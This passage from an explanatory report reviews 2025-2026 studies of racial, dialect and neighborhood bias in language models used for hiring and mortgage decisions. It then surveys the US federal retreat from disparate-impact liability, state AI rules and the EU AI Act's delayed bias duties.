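The dialect gap persists in much newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model received 15 short self-introductions, each written in both standard English and African American English, and classified the writer as hireable or not. All 19 classified the writer as hireable less often for the African American English versions, by 30.5 percentage points on average, and the gap was statistically significant in 14 of them.

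In a separate test that changed only first names, the same 19 models all rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names. The difference averaged 3.1 points and was not significant in any single model. An employer who ran only this test would conclude that the models were neutral or slightly favored Black applicants. However, 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

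The 30-point gap is probably larger than it would be with real applications. The introductions said almost nothing about qualifications, so the models had little to judge except the style. Törnberg also produced the dialect versions by applying a fixed list of grammatical features, and real speakers may use fewer of them when they write to an employer. Each prompt contained ten texts, almost always including some in each dialect, which encourages the models to compare the dialects.

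Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare texts than when they rate each one alone. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 translated tweets as Hofmann's team and had three models rate them from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. When the models were given one tweet at a time, most of the gaps between dialects were small or moderate. One of the largest was in ratings of how articulate a tweet was, with standard English scoring 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations higher. Most gaps grew when the models were given both versions of a tweet together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Some additional versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase. An employer that asks a model to rank candidates against each other may therefore get more dialect bias than one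 that has it score each candidate separately.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in did not remove the gap, and it widened the side-by-side gap for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that models' prejudice is hidden when race is explicit. But the two experiments tested different things. Hofmann's team named a racial group and gave the models no text to judge, while Kondapally's team gave them the tweet and a label for its dialect.

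A small experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 also found a gap in job choices. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, gave the model 15 pairs of sentences and made it choose between software engineer and janitor for each writer. It chose software engineer for 7 of the 15 writers of standard English and 1 of the 15 writers of African American English. An instruction to judge the content and ignore the dialect raised the second figure to 6. Llama 3.2 kept describing the writers of African American English as lazy and stupid even when given the same instruction. The exact rates are unreliable because the experiment used only 15 pairs.

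### Is the penalty about race?

A language model might judge text in African American English less favourably because it associates the dialect with Black people, or because it treats any departure from standard English as a sign of poor education. Hofmann and colleagues tested the second explanation with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain their results.

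Research on German shows that models can penalize a dialect even when no racial difference is involved. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired 350 Wikipedia passages in dialects such as Bavarian and Low German with standard German versions. Ten models then had to decide, for example, which of two writers to send to a recruiter for psychiatrists and which to a recruiter for farmworkers. More than 95% of the time, GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education. A forced choice like this can turn a slight preference into an extreme result. Typing errors are not the main explanation for the bias, because in a related test that matched adjectives to writers, standard German with random errors generally produced less bias than real dialect.

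A language model may penalise African American English because it treats the dialect as a sign that the writer is Black, as it might treat a name, or as a sign of little schooling, or both. The first is demographic discrimination. The second is closer to proxy discrimination, and an employer would have to show that the job requires standard English, which is much harder to argue for a warehouse worker than for an editor.

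None of these studies tested a complete job application, and few applicants are likely to write a cover letter in dialect. The risk is greater where software scores interview transcripts or, as Hofmann and colleagues mention, examines applicants' social media posts.

### One mortgage application, two neighborhoods

Early tests of language models in lending stated the applicant's race. In 2024 Donald Bowen and colleagues turned 1,000 real mortgage records into 6,000 applications that varied the applicant's race and credit score, and GPT-4 Turbo's decisions differed by race. A lender that told a model an applicant's race would risk a claim of disparate treatment, so tests that show whether a model reacts to facts that only suggest race are more useful.

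*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which also describes Bowen's experiment, reports such a test. The researchers started with real applications from 2023 in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Each came from a census tract (a small area used for official statistics) where at least half of the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. The researchers matched each tract with a mostly white tract of similar income in the same metropolitan area. This gave them 8,373 pairs in which the applicant's income, debts and loan were identical and only the neighborhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents differed.

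Four models decided whether to approve each version. Three of them denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often in most of the 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap, 20.6 points before rounding, was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York. Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of those applications with their original location and 34.0% of the same applications with a mostly white neighborhood. Its approval rates were 45.3% and 66.0%, a ratio of 0.69. Gaps were generally larger for Black and Hispanic neighborhoods than for Asian ones.

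Mistral 7B showed almost no gap (0.6 points on average), so an auditor who checked only its approvals and denials would have found little to report.

### Different reasons for the same denial

US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, so that applicants know what to fix or dispute. The models had to choose their reasons from nine standard codes, including the debt-to-income ratio, collateral and "other". To compare these reasons fairly, Agarwal and colleagues used only the pairs in which a model had denied both versions.

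Mistral gave more reasons, and vaguer ones, for denying the minority-neighborhood versions. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the same applicants in mostly white neighborhoods. It cited "other", which doesn't tell applicants what to correct, in 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighborhood denials and 7.7% of the matched denials. Those two percentages are based on at most 78 pairs, but the gap in "other" was significant in 11 of the 15 combinations.

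Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Llama 3.1 8B cited collateral more often for the minority versions in 13 combinations, although both versions had the same ratio of loan to home value. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black neighborhoods in Georgia, compared with 45.9% of the matched denials. The prompt contained no credit history, so the model invented this reason in both groups.

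The researchers also checked whether the models were copying real lenders' reasoning. They divided the number of reasons the model and the lender shared by the number of different reasons given by either. If a lender cited debt and collateral and a model cited collateral, cash and "other", they share one reason out of four and score 0.25. Average scores were low, from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, they were slightly lower for the minority versions, so the additional reasons were mostly not ones the applicant's actual lender had given.

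### Telling the models to be fair

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test with three different instructions. One told the models to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate. Another told them to ignore the neighborhood's demographics, and the last told them to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the minority version, averaged over the 15 combinations:

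| Model | No instruction | Obey the law | Ignore the neighborhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama for finance | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Telling models which facts to ignore helped Llama 3.1 8B most, but more than five points of its gap remained. Vaguer appeals to fairness widened some gaps.

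Two of the three fairness instructions also made the reasons vaguer and less useful. Without an instruction, the four models gave "other" as a reason significantly more often for the minority version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. This rose to 35 when the prompt told them to obey the law and 29 when it told them to act as examiners, but fell to 15 when it told them to ignore the neighborhood. Llama 3.1 8B cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods under all three instructions, but not without them.

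### How far the neighborhood result reaches

The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents outright, which is about as obvious a proxy as a lender could supply. The percentage was one of only eight facts about the loan, with no credit score or savings, so the models may have relied on it more than they would with a full file. Listing it could also suggest that the lender wanted the model to consider it. A more realistic test would give the model an ordinary street address or postcode and check whether it inferred the racial mix.

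Neighbourhood income also differed slightly within pairs, because the researchers accepted matches up to 10% apart. That difference seems unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but changing only the minority percentage would have ruled it out as a cause.

Real lenders had denied every application in the test. These applicants were probably closer to the approval threshold than most, so a small influence could more easily change the decision. If lenders deny 10% of all applications, and a model has a 12-point gap between neighbourhoods on those but none on the other 90%, its gap across all applications would be 1.2 points. Nobody knows how these models would treat the applications that lenders approved.

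The models were also small and no longer new, and the researchers used a different prompt format from the one the models were trained on, which could have made the fairness instructions in particular less effective. The study gives lenders a good reason to keep neighbourhood demographics out of prompts and to audit the reasons for denials, but it does not show that current leading models have gaps this large.

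### Differences inside the model

A model can give equal answers and still process two groups' applications differently. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied this at the Bank of England with 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, identical except that one had a white name and the other a Black name. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27% of the white-name versions and 27.13% of the Black-name versions. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favoring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

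Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the model's internal numbers for the two groups, much as Karvonen and Marks had done. Gemma recalculates these numbers in 48 steps called layers. At every layer, the researchers subtracted the numbers for the white name in each pair from those for the Black name, then averaged the results over all the pairs. The size of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even at its largest, it was only about 1% of the size of the internal numbers.

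To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it while the model was reading an application:

new numbers = original numbers + strength × difference

They tried this on 32 white-name applications that Gemma had approved. In some middle layers, a strength of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushing Black-name applications toward the white-name average changed few decisions and did not turn denials into approvals.

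Adding the difference in the later layers had little effect, even though it was larger there. To test whether the later differences were just noise, the researchers took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, where a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. The late difference was evidently not just noise, though because it was larger, each unit of strength would also have made a bigger change.

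As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. That suggests the effect depends on something that separates Black from white names, not just on changing the name. But the differences within a racial group were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same strength disturbed the model less. A better comparison would use disturbances of equal size. An attempt to break the difference between Black and white names down into recognizable concepts found none related to race, so that difference might partly reflect social class or something else associated with the names.

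The experiment shows that Gemma keeps information related to applicants' names and that amplifying this information can change its decisions. It does not show that the information changes decisions in ordinary use. Replacing a white name with a Black one introduces the difference at its normal strength, about 1, and this had almost no effect on approvals. A model has to represent different names differently to process text, so doing so is not a fault.

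The direction of the effect also varied between models. Qwen2.5 14B likewise showed no gap by name, but its reversals were mainly on Black-name applications. In Llama 3.1 8B, strong pushes made the answers incoherent. The experiment therefore does not show that all of these models share a hidden prejudice against Black applicants.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice of signal can matter. The model treated Black and white names equally in these mortgage applications and favored Black names by three points in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, but it denied applications from minority neighborhoods 12 points more often on average. The comparison is not exact because the prompts also differed in other ways, but a lender could not have predicted the neighborhood result from either name test.

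Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require developers to show that adding demographic differences at sensitive layers does not systematically change a model's decisions. Regulators would have to decide how large an added difference to test, because testing at up to 40 times the normal difference could fail a model whose ordinary decisions are fair.

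## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over disparate impact

Since April 2025 the US federal government has been trying to end liability for disparate impact, while several states have applied it to AI. A lender's model may deny more applications from minority neighborhoods, as several language models did in tests, even if nobody at the lender wanted that result. A rejected applicant who sued would then usually have to claim disparate impact, because disparate treatment requires evidence that the lender based its decision on race.

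### What each theory reaches

The table shows whether each fault would give someone a plausible claim under US law:

| Fault | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone over a certain age | Yes | Yes |
| A firm penalizes distant addresses in order to exclude a group | Yes | Yes |
| A firm penalizes distant addresses to reduce turnover | No | Yes, unless the firm can justify it |
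| A model learns from managers' biased grades | Usually not | Yes, unless the firm can justify it |
| A model makes more mistakes about a group and selects fewer of its members | No | Yes, unless the firm can justify it |
| A model makes more mistakes about a group but selects it at the same rate | No | Doubtful |
| An image generator draws almost no female engineers | No | No |

A language model that reacts to names is a harder case than an age limit. Someone at iTutorGroup had to set the age limit, but an employer that uses a chatbot never tells it to prefer certain names. If the employer has not run a swap test, it can truthfully say that it did not know about the preference. A rejected applicant might then need to rely on disparate impact even for demographic discrimination. That claim could also be weak, as with Screen 1, the invented screen that reacts to names, which had a selection-rate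 ratio of 0.92.

### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability, including under Title VII. He gave the attorney general and the head of the EEOC 45 days to review their pending cases, and all agencies 90 days to review existing settlements and court orders. He also revoked earlier presidents' approval of parts of the Justice Department's rules for organizations that receive federal money.

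Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains that Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to include disparate impact, and that a president can't repeal a statute. Applicants can therefore still sue employers, but they can expect much less help from the government.

The EEOC told its field offices on September 15, 2025, to stop working on complaints that rested only on disparate impact. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), staff had to close these cases by the end of the month, with limited exceptions, and send the workers letters allowing them to sue. A worker who receives such a letter has 90 days to sue. One worker sued the EEOC in October, arguing that the law requires it to investigate such complaints (Mondaq's *EEOC issues directive to close all pending charges alleging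 only disparate impact*).

The agency has also lost much of its ability to investigate hiring software. It eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists and withdrew its guidance on AI and disability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, another neutral criterion that can exclude one group more than another (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

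On December 8 the EEOC commissioners voted two to one to rescind the 1978 selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. They also ended the annual workforce reports that tens of thousands of companies had to file, as the Associated Press reported in *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Workers who sue on their own will have to get this workforce data from the employer.

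Credit regulators went further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, proposed in November 2025 to remove the effects test that had applied since 1977. It received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The CFPB published the final rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21 (CFPB, 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

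The new rule makes three changes, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. It provides that there is no disparate-impact liability under the Act. It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate. It also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programs for underserved borrowers.

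Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral fact as a stand-in for race or sex. But a regulator who finds that a model penalizes certain addresses would now have to show why the lender adopted the penalty, and there may be no such reason if the model learned the pattern automatically during training.

### What "on the basis of" means

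The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other listed traits. The CFPB argues that these words concern a lender's reasons. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and home loans, contain broader phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, relying partly on that wording. Congress had already used such phrases in both laws when it passed the credit law in 1974, so the CFPB can argue that Congress left them out deliberately.

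Defenders reply that "on the basis of" can itself refer to effects. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) cites the Court's view in *Inclusive Communities* that a law covers disparate impact if its wording addresses a practice's effects as well as intent, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. Lisa Rice, head of the National Fair Housing Alliance, said, "The statute did not change." Defenders can also point to the congressional reports behind the effects test and to the almost fifty years in which regulators appointed by both parties kept it.

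The CFPB has the better argument on wording, since "on the basis of" normally describes a reason. But the history favors defenders of the effects test, because Congress knew about it for decades and left it in place. Judges will have to weigh these arguments with little precedent. No federal appeals court had decisively ruled on the question when the rule came out, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

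### The lawsuits against the credit rule

Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two fair-lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington on May 27, 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the agency skipped required procedures. They also challenge the appointment of the agency's acting director (Orrick, 2026, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact liability*).

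The plaintiffs did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have operated under it since July. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that both sides agreed to seek a decision without a trial, based mainly on the CFPB's record of how it made the rule. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the loser will probably appeal and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

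A second case began in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, when the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued. In the press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), their lawyers point out that lenders still deny mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. Mortgages are a weak example of what the rule changes, because the Fair Housing Act still covers them. The rule matters more for credit cards, car loans and student loans, which that act mostly does not cover.

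### Does liability for gaps push firms toward quotas?

Critics also argue that disparate-impact law causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. According to Trump's order, the law "all but requires" businesses to consider race and balance their numbers by race to avoid being sued. The Mortgage Bankers Association made the same argument in September 2026 when it sued New Jersey over the state's new disparate-impact rule. The association says the safest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids lenders to do (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

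The argument is strong where a gap comes from different base rates. The invented screen that passed exactly the qualified applicants, 60 of 100 from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, had a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. The firm could reach 0.80 by passing eight unqualified people from B or rejecting ten qualified people from A, but either would mean treating people differently because of their group. It could also pass about 29% of the unqualified people in each group, which would treat everyone alike but require the firm to interview 29 people who can't do the job.

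The argument is much weaker where a gap comes from an avoidable proxy. In Screen 2, the invented screen that penalizes long commutes, a milder penalty raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.84 while applying the same rule to everyone. Nobody's score would depend on their race, although a critic might object that the firm chose the milder penalty because of its racial effects.

The law does not require equal results in either case, because a firm can defend a gap by showing that its practice is justified. Trump's order describes the presumption of discrimination as "near insurmountable", which is hard to reconcile with that defense. But the defense can be expensive, so a cautious firm might quietly adjust its numbers instead. Neither Trump's order nor Romero's account of the mortgage bankers' case reports how often this happens.

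New Jersey's rule makes the critics' worry more plausible. The state's Division on Civil Rights adopted the rule on December 15, 2025. It covers employment, housing, home lending and other areas. According to the mortgage bankers, someone challenging a lender can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically significant. Census figures include people who would never apply, so they could show a gap where the lender's own records show none.

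The bankers also say that businesses in housing and home lending must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. That is hard to prove for an AI model, because even exhaustive retraining does not rule out a better model with different inputs. Under the usual federal approach, the claimant has to identify the alternative, which is also hard for someone who can't see the model or its data. No judge has ruled on the New Jersey case.

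### Proxies that nobody chose

The best argument for disparate-impact liability is that a model can use a harmful proxy without anyone choosing it. Amazon's recruiting tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" without its engineers telling it to. The makers of the health-care software studied by Obermeyer and colleagues had it predict spending, apparently without seeing that this would understate Black patients' illness. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would give companies little legal reason to look for such problems.

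It might even discourage lenders from looking for proxies. A lender that tests its model, finds a proxy and keeps using it has created evidence that it knew what it was doing, which it could have avoided by never testing. Under disparate impact, a lender can be liable even if it didn't know about the proxy, so testing is more clearly in its interest.

Intent is also hard to prove when people make the decision. Duke Power began requiring a diploma for transfers out of its Labor department in the same year it dropped its racial bar, yet the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The company lost only because the Supreme Court considered the requirement's effects.

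The disparate impact doctrine could also help borrowers who rarely feature in this debate, such as the women who paid more than their risk justified on the lending platform that Coots and her colleagues studied. But since July 2026, these borrowers would first have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the statute.

### What the states require

Private lawsuits over hiring continue, including the case against Workday, whose age claims rest on disparate impact. State law matters more as federal agencies withdraw, but the states have taken different approaches to AI:

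| State | Rule | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | Employers may not use hiring software that discriminates, including through a proxy, and must keep its records for four years | October 2025 |
| New Jersey | Disparate-impact rules cover automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and home lending | December 2025 |
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use postcodes as a proxy | January 2026 |
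| Colorado | Companies must tell people about automated decisions and bad outcomes | January 2027, unless delayed |
| Connecticut | Employers must notify applicants, and courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias | October 2027 |

California's regulations use the broad definition of a proxy, a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one.

Colorado retreated furthest. Its 2024 AI Act would have made companies responsible for preventing algorithmic discrimination, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect. The new law, SB 26-189, drops that duty (DLA Piper, 2026, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*) and the requirement for companies to assess their systems' impact (Goodwin, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*).

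The replacement applies when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about someone. Companies have to disclose information about bad outcomes, such as a refusal or a noticeably worse price. A rejected applicant may therefore learn that software played a part, but nobody has to check whether it rejects one group more often.

Colorado's new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, if the state's attorney general finishes the required regulations by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could also delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*).

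Skadden's lawyers think Colorado was probably responding to federal pressure. Trump's 2025 order told the attorney general to look for ways federal law might override state rules on disparate impact, and the administration later set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The mortgage bankers are asking a court to find that federal law overrides New Jersey's rule.

### The European Union

European law's version of disparate impact is called indirect discrimination. Directives from 2000 prohibit neutral hiring practices that put people of a particular ethnic origin, religion or age at a disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This rule covers decisions made by software as well as by people.

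The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that develop the software. It classes most systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training and test data for likely biases and make sure the data represent the relevant people well enough. A developer could break these rules with a system like Screen 3, which selects both groups at the same rate but rejects more of the qualified people in group B, a fault that the two American theories barely cover.

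Those duties are not yet in force. EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay them, and the amendment took effect in July. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Testing for bias also requires data that European privacy law protects. Companies generally may not process information about someone's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation without a specific legal exception. Data on sex and age doesn't have this special protection, so bias by sex or age is easier to test for. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use the specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

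Under these conditions, developers must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymized records, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other companies, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. They must also record why they needed the data.

The exception allows developers to use sensitive data, but they still have to obtain it. Applicants who fear discrimination may decline to state their ethnic origin or religion, and a developer that infers these traits from names and addresses will face the same errors as American auditors.
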